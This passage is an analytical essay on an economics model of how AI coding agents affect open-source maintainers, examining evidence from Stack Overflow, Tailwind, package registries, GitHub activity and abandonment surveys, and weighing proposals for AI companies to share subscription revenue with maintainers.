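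The amount of direct contact maintainers have with users depends on how many people use packages directly, regardless of who they are. If 70 of the 100 original users switch to AI agents and 70 of the newcomers use packages directly, maintainers still have 100 direct users.

Let N be the number of users relative to the number before AI. The number of shared packages, again relative to its level before AI, is then

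N × (1 − v)

Theorem 3 is the case in which N equals 1. In the next table, the AI-mediated share stays at 70% and only N changes. The results come from the paper's equations at its preferred values, but the paper does not cover a growing number of users.

| Users after AI (100 before) | Direct users left | Packages developed | Shared packages | Average quality | Welfare of an average user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
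| 100 | 30 | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| 183 | 55 | −45% | −45% | 0 | 0 |
| 333 | 100 | +16% | 0 | +5% | +57% |

With 83% more users, the average user is as well off as before AI, even though developers share 45% fewer packages. With 233% more users, nobody is worse off. This calculation assumes that new users put no burden on maintainers, which is too optimistic if their agents send in bug reports.

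A fall in the number of people who visit projects, ask questions in public or pay for something would be evidence that AI use replaces direct contact with maintainers. Proof that most people now use packages through AI would not be enough, because the AI-mediated share is the same in every row. A high share of AI-written code would not be enough either.

Download counts are harder to interpret. A rise across most packages could mean either that more people were using them or that each user was installing them more often, for example because an agent downloads everything again for each new task.

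### Questions that moved into private chats

The largest recorded fall in public contact is at Stack Overflow. Learner reports that programmers asked more than 100,000 questions a month there just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and fewer than 1,500 in June 2026, a fall of more than 98%. The share of questions that get a response has halved from around 80%.

Stack Overflow was already losing activity before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused the whole decline. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) therefore compares Stack Overflow with similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two served Russian and Chinese speakers, whose access to ChatGPT was restricted. The others were mathematics forums, and the first version of ChatGPT was not much help with mathematics.

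Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the comparison sites. This estimates ChatGPT's effect if all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends. The estimate is probably low, because some people in Russia and China found ways to use ChatGPT and some mathematicians will have tried it too. ChatGPT was not just replacing repetitive questions from beginners, since experienced users cut back about as much as new ones and votes on posts did not change noticeably.

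No comparison of this kind exists for the rest of the decline, because chatbots have since become good at mathematics and available almost everywhere, leaving no obvious group of unaffected sites. Part of the later decline may also have been self-reinforcing, since people have less reason to ask on a site where only 40% of questions get a response.

Even so, an influx of new users cannot explain these figures. If the newcomers only ever talked to agents, the number of public questions would stay the same, but here people who used to ask in public have stopped. Wachs told Learner that the conversations still happen, but in private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from them.

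It is less clear that maintainers have lost much reward as a result. Anyone could answer a question on Stack Overflow, and often another user did. Many questions were about a programming language or a mistake in the asker's own code. The site did not pay maintainers, but they benefited indirectly, because a public answer could introduce later readers to a package, and a developer who answered well built a reputation that employers could check. A private answer from an agent provides neither benefit. But maintainers who used to spend evenings answering the same few questions now have that time free.

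The size of the fall in questions is a reason not to treat them as a measure of reward. If rewards had fallen in proportion, fewer than two of the original 100 shared packages would remain in the model. The model includes only one kind of contact, but different kinds clearly change at different rates, and some, such as security reports to curl, have increased.

### Tailwind's lost visitors and lost sales

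Visits to documentation are more closely connected to revenue, and Tailwind is the example Koren and others cite most often. Tailwind Labs, the company behind the free package, earns money from Tailwind Plus, a collection of ready-made page components and templates that customers buy once and can use indefinitely.

In January 2026 a contributor proposed on GitHub that Tailwind publish its documentation in a form easier for language models to read. Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, declined. He explained that the company had laid off three-quarters of its engineering team the day before because of AI's effect on its business. Tailwind was growing faster than ever, he wrote, but visits to the documentation were down about 40% from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80%. Customers discovered the paid products only through the documentation. If AI could read it more easily, fewer people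 would visit and the company would sell even less.

The comment spread widely, and within days Google's AI Studio team and Vercel announced they would sponsor the project. The sponsorship depended on public alarm about a package that almost every web developer knows, and the maintainer of an obscure package could hardly expect the same response.

Tailwind is better evidence of replacement than a high AI-mediated share would be, because the number of visits fell while use of the package grew. If every package lost 40% of its direct contact, the model would predict 40% fewer shared packages, regardless of the AI-mediated share.

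But the lost visits explain only part of the lost revenue. If revenue per visit had stayed the same, revenue would have fallen by 40%, not 80%. With 60% of the visits and 20% of the revenue, the company earned about a third as much per visit. This is a rough calculation because Wathan said when visits began to fall but not when revenue did.

One explanation is that AI replaced the paid product itself. Tailwind Plus sells components such as pricing tables and sign-up forms, which an agent can produce in Tailwind's style within seconds. A developer who sees the advertisement may no longer need the product.

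The fall in revenue has other possible explanations. Free collections such as shadcn/ui, which also builds on Tailwind, compete with the paid one. Customers pay only once, so sales may slow as the company runs out of interested developers. The visitors who disappeared may also have been the most likely to buy. Someone starting a new website needs both the documentation and a set of components, and people now readily give that job to an agent. If that is the main reason, lost contact could account for more of the fall than the simple calculation suggests.

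A business that does not depend on a package's documentation has had a similar fall. Josh Comeau, who teaches web development online, told Learner that enrolments in the course he released this year were a third of those at his earlier launches. Other people in technical education were seeing similar declines. Some of Comeau's former audience may never have heard of the new course. But a programmer who can ask an agent for help has less reason to pay for a course even after seeing it advertised, and the same probably applies to Tailwind's components.

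This would be worse for companies like Tailwind Labs than the paper assumes, because their remaining direct users would also bring in less revenue than before. If a visit to Tailwind's documentation now brings in only a third as much, winning back every lost visitor would restore revenue to only a third of its old level. Tailwind's case would also be less relevant to maintainers who sell nothing, because they have no product for AI to replace.

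### What happens to packages that AI recommends

Learner reports that Koren and colleagues have since looked beyond Tailwind in experiments with six coding models. They found that downloads rose sharply for packages the models often recommended, but the additional downloads did not lead to the kind of engagement that usually sustains maintainers. The January paper does not include these experiments, so this account relies on Learner's newspaper article, which does not explain how the researchers measured engagement or which packages they used for comparison.

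The comparison matters because models may recommend packages that were already becoming more popular for other reasons. Learner reports that engagement did not rise with downloads, not that it fell. This supports the paper's assumption that AI-mediated users are worth little to maintainers. But it does not show that those users would otherwise have used packages directly, because 233 new users who never visit a project would produce the same pattern.

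*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) used a clearer comparison. In October 2021 GitHub made its Copilot assistant available in more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month. Copilot fully supported the programming language Python but not R, which is popular in statistics. Batikas therefore used 36 months of data on 1,351 packages available for both languages.

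Copilot's availability raised downloads of Python packages by 10.3%. It also raised the number of forks, the copies of a project that GitHub users make to change it, by 2.6%. Forks per download therefore fell by about 7%. If forks are a reasonable measure of direct contact with maintainers, Copilot brought in new use without replacing that contact.

This result may not hold for agents. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool, and its users still had to understand an unfamiliar package well enough to accept or reject a suggestion. Forks are also only one form of contact, and someone can fork a project without reading its documentation or seeing an advertisement there.

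The gains varied with how many other projects depended on a package before Copilot arrived. The table divides the packages into four equal groups by this number.

| Existing dependents | Forks | Downloads | New dependents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Second quarter | No detectable change | +8.7% | No detectable change |
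| Third quarter | +2.8% | +29.0% | No detectable change |
| Most | +5.4% | +8.8% | +0.219 |

New dependents went only to the packages that others already relied on most. To find out why, Batikas had models similar to Copilot complete import statements, the lines in which a program names the packages it uses. The models suggested packages from the top group 2.33 times as often as other packages. Their suggestions predicted which packages gained dependents, but how often a package appeared in the training data did not. The models showed the same bias in R, but the packages they favoured there did not gain dependents.

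By a standard measure of diversity, the Python projects ended up depending on the equivalent of 28 fewer packages out of 961, a loss of about 3%. Batikas considers this a lower bound because an agent can add a package to a project's dependencies without waiting for a person to accept the suggestion.

The top group's larger gain in forks fits poorly with the newspaper's account of the six-model experiments, in which recommended packages gained downloads but not engagement. One possible reason is that a person who accepts a suggestion sees the package's name and may look it up, while a person using an agent may never see it.

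A newer test suggests that agents have habits of their own. Schipper (2026), in *Nobody asked for it*, gave 23 models the same three tasks in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, across 266 runs in five agent programs. Each model family tended to use a recognizable set of tools. Most models also added data fields that the instructions did not mention. This is one developer's test on a few small tasks, but it shows how a package could gain or lose users simply because people switched models.

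An agent's maker may also benefit from the choice. Amplifying (2026), which studies what coding agents choose, gave two agents, Dots and Muse, the same request for an app. OpenAI's Dots defaulted to OpenAI's own platform, which runs on Cloudflare's infrastructure, rather than separate services from other companies. Muse used four different combinations of tools but did not finish publishing its apps. These choices concerned hosting and services more than packages, but they matter to a maintainer who gives away a package and sells hosting for it, because an agent could install the package and then host the app on the agent maker's platform.

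If agents favour established packages, a good new package may lose both users and visits from people who would have rejected it. A programmer comparing five calendar packages looks at five project pages and may remember the maintainers of the four rejected packages for the next job. That can't happen if an agent goes straight to the best-known package.

### Is the gap between downloads and engagement specific to AI?

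Some packages have enormous numbers of downloads and little public attention for reasons unrelated to users switching to AI. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares software kits that developers use to build AI agents. Anthropic's kit had 103.8 million downloads a month but only 3,300 stars on GitHub, or about 31,000 monthly downloads per star. MetaGPT, another kit, had 42,000 downloads a month and 67,500 stars, or less than one monthly download per star.

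The paper attributes the popularity of Anthropic's kit to other packages that depend on it and install it automatically. MetaGPT seems to have attracted researchers who copied the project for experiments but rarely installed it as part of other software. For newer kits from companies such as Google, the paper points to automated build systems, which download packages repeatedly, and to business users, who seldom give stars to a supplier's software. These are untested interpretations of the figures, and the counts do not separate downloads by agents from the rest. Even so, a wide gap between downloads and stars is poor evidence of AI-mediated use.

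The same has long been true of most packages deep in a chain of dependencies, whose maintainers had few visitors even before AI. AI has more effect on packages that people used to choose and learn themselves, such as Tailwind. Comparing different packages can mix these two groups, so changes in visits to the same package over time are more informative.

Downloads by AI agents might attract human visitors to a project, because programmers often take popularity as a sign that a package is safe to use. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) tested the effect of popularity by buying GitHub stars for 100 packages, chosen at random from 622 new Python packages released around April 2023. The stars had no discernible effect on downloads, forks, issues or pull requests.

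The published version, by Shen, Sood and Weitzel, also reports an experiment that increased the number of human downloads, those that do not appear to come from automated systems. The additional downloads had no detectable effect on later downloads or on engagement. Neither experiment involved coding agents, but in the second, downloads rose without an increase in contact, as Koren and colleagues found for packages recommended by AI.

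An agent usually installs a package because a person wants something built, but nobody needed the packages that the researchers downloaded. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a person using an agent would otherwise have read the documentation or reported a bug. They also covered new, little-known packages, and only 100 packages received stars, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the experiments give maintainers little reason to hope that downloads by agents will attract human visitors to replace the ones they have lost.

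## Is the supply of open-source projects falling?

Koren and colleagues predict that while only developers use AI, they will build more packages, but the number they share as open source will stay the same (Theorem 2). Once users also adopt AI, both numbers will fall (Theorem 3). The optimists expect both to rise. In the model, that requires lower programming costs and either a large drop in the cost of sharing a package or many new users brought in by AI.

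### What to count

New repositories are the closest match for entry, since developers often put code on GitHub without expecting anyone else to use it. The number of packages that other people reuse is the best match for shared packages, because a shared package in the model has enough users to justify its upkeep. Survival is harder to measure. A package with no recent commits may simply be complete, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Weekend at Bernie's*, so whether anyone would respond to a bug report matters more.

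These counts differed widely even before coding agents. Koren and colleagues report that only 10.32 million of about 125 million GitHub repositories had ever received a star. They also found 840,419 JavaScript repositories published as npm packages, but only 392,828 projects that another project had ever depended on.

AI makes raw counts even less informative. Publishing a package used to take enough work that the author probably hoped for users. An agent can now write the documentation and publish the package in minutes. If the author forgets about it the next day, it still counts as a new package on npm, but in the model it is closer to the packages that developers build and never share.

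### New packages

npm has grown very quickly in 2026. The security company Socket keeps a copy of the registry, and Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, used it to count packages by the month of their creation. Developers published about 40,000 new packages a month in the second half of 2025 and about 100,000 a month by May 2026. To exclude fake and dead packages, Staltz also counted only those with at least 100 weekly downloads. That number rose from about 3,000 a month in mid-2025 to more than 10,000.

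The share of packages passing the download test rose slightly, from roughly 7.5% to 10%, when it should have fallen if most of the new packages were junk. But the test is easy to pass. A single automated build system that installs a package 15 times a day is enough, and Staltz acknowledges that some package authors may have inflated their downloads. The comparison is also uneven because packages from 2025 have had longer to lose their users than newer ones.

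Staltz attributes the growth to AI, partly because the share of new packages with an em dash in their introductory file rose from 5% to 30%. That rise suggests AI authorship but does not measure it. Packages without an em dash also increased, from about 38,000 to 70,000 a month, and AI may have written many of those too.

Other registries show a similar acceleration. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested whether growth in new packages changed after February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. They tried to exclude short-lived packages. The growth factors below are calculated from their estimates. A factor of 1.2, for example, would turn growth of 10% a year into 32%.

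| Registry | Language | New packages counted | Yearly growth multiplied by | Best-fitting date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python | Those with a second release within 90 days | 1.2 | August 2024 |
| crates.io | Rust | Those with more than one version | 3.3 | August 2025 |
| RubyGems | Ruby | Those still listed | 2.3 | May 2025 |
| Packagist | PHP | Additions minus removals | 1.7 | August 2025 |

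The dates make it hard to attribute the whole change to coding agents. For Python packages, the best-fitting date is six months before the Claude Code preview. The researchers tested only the months from August 2024 to August 2025, and three of the four best-fitting dates are at the edge of that period, so the real changes may have come earlier or later. Passing the screens is also weak evidence of use, since an agent can publish a second version within hours of the first.

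### Activity on GitHub

The number of new public repositories on GitHub rose by 67% in a year, according to Malo and colleagues. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the 12 months to September 2026. Contributions to public open-source projects reached 2.5 billion in that period, more than double the previous year's total (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). Most of the report's other totals combine public and private repositories, and none of them measures whether the software is useful (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

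Commits on GitHub grew by a factor of 2.7 in a year, from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion, according to the 2026 edition of its annual report. The 2025 edition gave the earlier year's total as nearly 1 billion, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, so GitHub must have changed what it counts. Comparing the two editions' totals would greatly exaggerate the growth, giving a 34-fold increase.

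Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total. In March they drafted about a sixth as many, which was 17% of that month's total. These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also rose, from about 90 million in March to roughly 160 million in September. GitHub cannot detect every agent, so the rise does not prove that people wrote more code themselves, but the figures show no sign of people withdrawing in large numbers.

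Developers are also contributing more to one another's projects. According to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, pushes and pull requests to public repositories in other countries grew by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Only one quarter since 2020 had faster growth. The total includes the pull requests that maintainers complain about, so the growth is not entirely good for projects.

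### Who writes the code in critical projects?

A surge in new projects could hide a decline in older, widely used ones. One sign would be people writing less code for those older projects.

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examined about 24,000 commits to 15 widely used projects in the first half of 2026. It counted a commit as AI-written if the author was an autonomous agent or if the commit credited an AI tool as co-author. Fewer than 1% met either condition.

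Nesbitt looked for four kinds of marker instead of two and found 4.13% over the same six months, in 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most used packages in 16 registries. Nesbitt then applied both methods to both samples, leaving out commits that only merge other work.

| Sample | RedMonk's two kinds of marker | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| The 5,682 repositories | 3.57% | 4.13% |

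The extra markers add about half a percentage point in either sample, and changing the sample adds about three. RedMonk chose projects partly by the size of their contributor base and favoured C, an older language. Nesbitt's sample has many smaller, newer repositories run by companies. AI use is also very uneven within Nesbitt's sample. In the year to July 2026, four-fifths of the active repositories had no marked commits, and a hundred repositories had 85% of the marked commits.

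Both results are minimums because people can use AI without saying so, but the trend is clearly upward. In Nesbitt's sample, the marked share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a rise from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Its share is higher partly because the study includes only projects with at least one AI-attributed commit.

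The AI share of contributions can rise without people contributing less. RedMonk found no measurable effect on human contributions. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) tracked pull requests in a million repositories that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical. The share with an AI co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Human-authored pull requests also rose over a few months, from about 300,000 to 400,000, then fell for two months in a row after March.

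That fall is the closest these figures come to showing a decline in human work, but it is weak evidence. AI World notes that contributions dip every April. People may also have started crediting agents for work they would previously have submitted under their own names alone.

### Projects that closed their source

Cal.com, a scheduling program that competed with Calendly by being open source, closed its code in April 2026. The company said that AI tools for finding security flaws had made publishing code "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". It kept a smaller version open under a permissive licence, without features such as team accounts. Discourse, which makes forum software, rejected the argument a few days later and kept its code open.

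In the model, Cal.com's stated reason corresponds to a higher cost of sharing rather than a lower reward per user. Cal.com may also have had a commercial reason. Bleasel thinks cheap AI-made copies most threaten companies whose main appeal is being an open, less expensive version of an existing product, because a copy has the same appeal. Cal.com would lose customers to such copies even if people kept reading its documentation.

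In February, the whiteboard project tldraw suggested a partial withdrawal, moving its tests to a private repository so that nobody could have an agent use them to rebuild the software. Steve Ruiz later said the proposal was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

Companies were already restricting open-source software before AI agents. Elastic and Redis changed their licences after cloud providers began selling hosted versions of their products, and both later returned to an open-source licence. A few prominent closures are therefore weak evidence that withdrawals are becoming more common. Measuring the trend would require counting the projects that change their licences in each direction. The count should exclude projects that only refuse outside contributions, since they still share their code.

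### How many packages are already abandoned?

The best recent data on abandonment come from Nesbitt, who checked in May 2026 whether 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used packages were still maintained.

| Status | What happened in the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular commits by people, or a release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with write access still responded | 20.2% |
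| Dead | The owner had archived the repository, or nobody with write access responded to issues or pull requests | 12.1% |
| Unknown | No activity, and nobody reported a problem | 18.9% |

The share of dead projects is 8.1% for PyPI, 11.3% for npm and 20.2% for Go. Nesbitt worries more about the dormant projects. In 156 of them, only one person with write access had done anything all year, so each project would be dead if that person left.

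These numbers are alarming for security but provide almost no support for the paper. They are a snapshot, so they cannot show whether abandonment is rising. The dead packages with the most dependents are mostly tiny npm utilities whose maintainers stopped working on them long before AI agents could have taken away their visitors.

Data from the Linux distribution Debian point the same way. A package whose developers have stopped releasing new versions can still look healthy, because some measures check how close it is to the latest version. Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, added signs of maintenance to such a measure for 11,047 Debian packages. Of those that had looked low-risk, 62.2% turned out to be high-risk. Their last commit was on average 2,019 days old (about five and a half years).

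### Which prediction fits so far?

As of December 2026, the decline in Theorem 3 has not appeared in these counts. Developers are creating far more packages and repositories, as both Theorem 2 and the optimists predict. Their predictions differ on shared packages, where Staltz's figures support the optimists because the number of new npm packages with at least some downloads has more than tripled. But this does not show that the amount of useful software has tripled. Demirer and colleagues found that new phone apps have also multiplied without attracting more ratings in total.

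A count of new packages is also a poor measure of the total supply. The monthly figures in Staltz's chart suggest that roughly 240,000 packages created before 2026 still had at least 100 weekly downloads. By this estimate, the extra packages of early 2026 increased the total by less than a tenth. If maintainers abandoned older packages at a slightly higher rate, the number of maintained packages could fall even in a record year for new ones. The registries' totals would not show this decline, because abandoned packages usually remain available to install.

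Any such decline would take time to appear. Maintainers who lose their visitors may carry on for months out of habit or in the hope that the visitors will return. Researchers must then wait before calling a project abandoned. Earlier studies cited in *Beyond the Grave* (2026) required one or two years without activity, and some found that developers came back or that new ones took over. A maintainer who gave up in January 2026 would not count as gone until January 2027 at the earliest, or January 2028 under the two-year rule. The current data therefore cannot rule out the model's long-run prediction.

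The most direct test would be to repeat Nesbitt's survey every year on the same repositories. A rise in the dead and dormant shares would be a warning even if the number of new packages kept growing. Researchers could also check how many packages created in 2026 still have a responsive maintainer and outside users a year later, and compare the result with that for 2023 packages at the same age.

Linux distributions could provide an earlier signal. Debian and Fedora keep public records of packages that have lost their maintainer within the distribution, according to *How open source projects change hands* (2026), and Fedora retires a package if nobody claims it within six weeks. The records mostly cover volunteers who package other people's software, so they would show a loss of volunteer labour more directly than a loss of original developers.

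Heavier workloads could also lead maintainers to abandon projects, so a rise in abandonment would not by itself show that lost rewards were the cause. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare packages that have similar workloads but depend to different degrees on visitors to their documentation. If Koren and colleagues are right, maintainers who found customers or jobs through their documentation should leave sooner than those whose employers pay them to maintain a package.

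## Could maintainers be paid without direct contact?

Theorem 3 predicts a decline because users who go through AI bring maintainers nothing. Paying maintainers for those users would reduce the decline or might prevent it. Theorem 4 gives the reward per user that would keep developers building as many packages as before AI. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could pay part of it from subscription revenue.

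The 11% and 84% thresholds below come from the paper. The other results are calculated from its equations at the preferred values, assuming 70% of users go through AI unless otherwise stated.

### How far the reward can fall

A 1% rise in the reward per user raises entry by 1.25%, and a 1% rise in the productivity multiplier raises it by 0.375%. Entry therefore stays at its old level or higher if

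(π/π₀)^1.25 × u^0.375 ≥ 1

Since u is (1 − v)^(−1/3), this simplifies to

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^0.1

The paper calls the exponent ω and gives its general form as

ω = (1/θ) / (1/β + 1/σ − 1/γ)

With v at 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.3^0.1, or 0.89. If the reward per user falls by more than about 11%, developers build fewer packages than they did before AI. When maintainers depend entirely on direct contact, the reward per user falls by 70%.

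The margin is small because AI lowers the cost of building a package by only about 12% in the model. If the software share, β, were raised to the paper's upper bound of 2/3, the largest tolerable fall in the reward would be 20%. Labour savings, which Theorem 4 leaves out, would have a larger effect. If programmers needed half as much time to build a package, the reward could fall by more than 40%.

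### Two ways to make up the difference

Koren and his co-authors split the old reward into two parts. A fraction α comes from sources that do not depend on whether people use a package directly or through AI, such as enterprise licences. The rest depends on how people use it, and an AI-mediated user contributes less of this part than a direct user does. The vibe discount, ρ, is the fraction lost. Together they give

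π/π₀ = 1 − (1 − α) × ρ × v

The assumption behind Theorem 3 corresponds to α = 0 and ρ = 1. Under Corollary 3, entry stays at its old level only if (1 − α) × ρ is at most 0.16.

Corollaries 4 and 5 describe the two extremes. If all revenue depends on how people use packages, each AI-mediated user must contribute at least 84% as much as a direct user. If AI-mediated users contribute nothing, at least 84% of revenue must come from sources that do not depend on how people use packages. If half of the old revenue came from such sources, each AI-mediated user would have to contribute 68% as much to the other half as a direct user does.

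The 84% in Corollary 5 is a share of revenue before AI. Once most direct users had gone, the same income would make up about 95% of what maintainers still earned. This income also has to grow with the number of users, because the model multiplies the whole reward by a package's user base. Enterprise licences meet this requirement fairly well, but a fixed grant does not.

Koren and colleagues judge that enterprise and foundation funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source, citing their section on industry trends. That section gives large enterprises' share of the market for open-source services but doesn't break down maintainers' income, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

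The model's formula also implies that revenue from outside direct engagement can prevent collapse even if AI-mediated users contribute nothing, although Koren et al. write that it can slow the decline but "cannot prevent collapse" in that case. Suppose a fifth of the old revenue does not depend on how people use packages. The reward then never falls below a fifth of its old level, while packages keep becoming more useful as AI improves. User welfare is lowest when three-quarters of users go through AI, at 15% below its pre-AI level, and it is back at that level by the time 94% do, though developers would still be sharing 75% fewer packages.

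### Is the old number of packages the right target?

Under Theorem 4, the number of packages developers build stays the same. Users benefit from the packages developers share, and benefit more when these are better and easier to use. The next table compares four levels of reward.

| Reward per user | Contribution of an AI-mediated user, if α = 0 | Packages developed | Shared packages | Average quality | User welfare |
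|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of old level | 0 | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| 55% | 35% | −45% | −45% | 0 | 0 |
| 89% | 84% | 0 | −11% | +4% | +44% |
| 100% | 100% | +16% | 0 | +5% | +57% |

The reward that Theorem 4 requires would leave users 44% better off than before AI. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, called the 84% contribution an unrealistic threshold. That may well be true, but a much smaller contribution would keep users from being worse off than before AI.

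User welfare rises by 0.75% with each 1% rise in the reward and by 1.125% with each 1% rise in productivity. It holds up if

(π/π₀)^0.75 × u^1.125 ≥ 1

which simplifies to

π/π₀ ≥ (1 − v)^(σ/θ)

The same condition keeps average quality from falling. The exponent σ/θ is 0.5 at the preferred values, so the reward must stay above the square root of 0.3, or about 55% of its old level. To reach that level, AI-mediated users would have to contribute about 35% as much as direct users. If they contributed nothing, 35% of the old revenue would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use packages.

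The uncertainty about β and γ does not affect this threshold, but the values of σ and θ do. With θ at 4 instead of 3, AI-mediated users would have to contribute 48%.

The paper's simpler threshold, ρ = σ/θ, matches this result when v is small, because (1 − v)^0.5 is then close to 1 − 0.5v. As more people switch, the threshold becomes too strict.

| AI-mediated share of use | Contribution needed to keep entry | Contribution needed to keep quality and welfare |
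|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 49% |
| 50% | 87% | 41% |
| 70% | 84% | 35% |
| 90% | 77% | 24% |

The contribution needed from each AI-mediated user falls with adoption because, in the model, more people switch only if AI has become more useful.

For policy, 35% is better treated as a minimum than a goal. At that level, users are only as well off as they were before AI, because the loss of packages cancels out what they gained from it. The market also supplied too few packages even before AI, so a higher reward would still be worth paying for.

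Users could afford either target. By the paper's estimate, development costs are 0.1% of what users gain from software. These costs take up half of maintainers' reward, so the whole reward was about 0.2% of users' gains before AI. The hard part is collecting such small amounts from so many people and getting them to the right maintainers.

### How a "Spotify for open source" would work

Under the paper's main proposal, packages would stay free to download, and AI companies would share their subscription revenue with the maintainers. Its other proposals are grants, sponsorship, and licences or services that maintainers could sell to companies. In *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, an article on the German technology site heise, Masiero wrongly reports that the paper recommends making open-source software available only for a fee.

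The proposal, which the authors compare to Spotify, has three steps:

1. AI coding platforms record which packages their agents load, and someone audits the records.
2. The platforms use these records to attribute use to particular packages.
3. Each platform divides part of its subscription revenue among the maintainers according to that use.

Recording which packages agents use looks easy, because AI platforms already measure their customers' use in detail. Koren's experiments with coding models show what such a record could contain. He explained on Practical AI that he and his co-authors gave seven models written descriptions of 100 popular websites, with no mention of any technology, and asked them to build each site from scratch. They stopped each model once it had installed its packages, which gave them a list of its choices. A package's weekly downloads rose by roughly 3–5% for each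 additional website for which models recommended it, while its GitHub stars stayed flat or fell. Payments based on agents' records would reward this use.

The paper leaves open how to divide the money. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 subscribers and sets aside $1 a month from each subscription. It could pool the $1,000 and pay maintainers each time an agent loads their package. Or it could divide each subscriber's dollar among the packages that subscriber's agent loaded.

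Koren and colleagues expect revenue sharing to bring ρ close to zero. How close it gets depends on the share of revenue that AI companies hand over, which the paper does not specify. Money would also have to make up for lost reputation and job offers. The model adds these rewards together, but a maintainer who hoped employers would notice their work may not see a small monthly payment as a substitute.

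### Inflated use and hidden dependencies

The choice between the two rules matters most for fraud. Suppose 999 of 1,000 subscribers have their agents load 100 packages a month, while the last one maintains a package and has an agent load it 100,000 times. Under the pooled rule, this person collects half of the money, about $500, for a $20 subscription. If the company divides each subscription separately, they can get back at most their own dollar. The second rule is also closer to the model, in which every user is worth the same amount however heavily they use a package.

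Public popularity counts would be easier to manipulate than an audited record. Shen and Sood bought the GitHub stars for their experiment, and if stars determined payments, other people could profit by buying them too.

Even if nobody inflated download counts, paying by download would distribute money oddly. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement with the organizations behind the main package registries, forecasts that these registries will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026. If $1 billion were divided equally among 10 trillion downloads, each would bring in a hundredth of a cent. Nolan Lawson's small library blob-util, with 5 million downloads a week, would receive about $26,000 a year, and a package with 100 downloads a week would receive about 50 cents.

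Most packages in a program are there because another package depends on them. If platforms paid only for the packages an agent picked, the maintainers of those dependencies would get nothing. If platforms paid equally for every installed package, a ten-line utility would earn as much as a large framework, and maintainers could increase their income by splitting one package into several.

A third option is for each package to pass on part of its payment. If every package kept half, in Learner's chain from the *Financial Times* app, axios would keep 50 cents of each dollar, babel 25 cents, and Node and Python 12.5 cents each. But Node and Python are usually on the computer before the agent starts work, so a record of what the agent installed might miss both. Under any such rule, someone would also have to decide what each layer is worth.

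If agents favour established packages, as the models Batikas tested did, paying maintainers by use would direct money towards those packages, even though Koren expects promising newcomers to struggle most.

### Would AI companies avoid the packages they have to pay for?

If a platform had to pay a fee each time its agent loaded a package, it could save money by having the agent write the code itself. *FU-AUTHOR* (2026) describes a similar problem in proposals to pay writers according to how much their work influences AI output. It shows that AI companies could keep the value of a writer's work while shifting the measured influence, and therefore the payment, to copyright-free text. They could do this without breaking the rules or knowing exactly how influence was measured.

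Package installs are easier to measure than a text's influence, because the computer either downloads the package or does not. But when an agent reproduces a function from its training instead of installing the package, there is no download to count. Even large packages can now be reproduced this way. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, notes that Steve Faulkner of the internet company Cloudflare rebuilt the web framework Next.js in a week.

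Avoiding a small fee would rarely justify rebuilding a framework, because the company would also have to maintain its copy, but it could easily justify rewriting a short function. Sharing a fixed percentage of subscription revenue would largely remove the incentive to rebuild code, because the company would pay the same total whatever its agents loaded. The company could still influence which projects received the money. Anthropic, for example, owns Bun and would keep any payment for its agents' use of it.

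### Would rival companies join?

An AI company that paid maintainers while its competitors did not would have higher costs, and its competitors could still use the packages it supported for free. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme requires AI companies to coordinate, and write that what is missing is "coordination and will".

Whitacre has tried to start something similar by proposing that large cloud providers add a line for open source to their invoices. He discussed the idea with a couple of companies and concluded that coordination and will are "quite costly". He also points out that musicians are not fond of Spotify, and quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that voluntary payments can ever reach a level people consider sufficient.

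AI companies have already pooled smaller sums. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money is for security work, including help for maintainers handling large numbers of AI-generated reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve that problem.

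Replacing lost rewards would cost far more. For every $1 billion a year that maintainers gained from direct contact with users before AI, AI-mediated users would have to bring in about $590 million a year to preserve entry, or $250 million to preserve user welfare. The total cost is unknown because the paper does not estimate what direct contact was worth.

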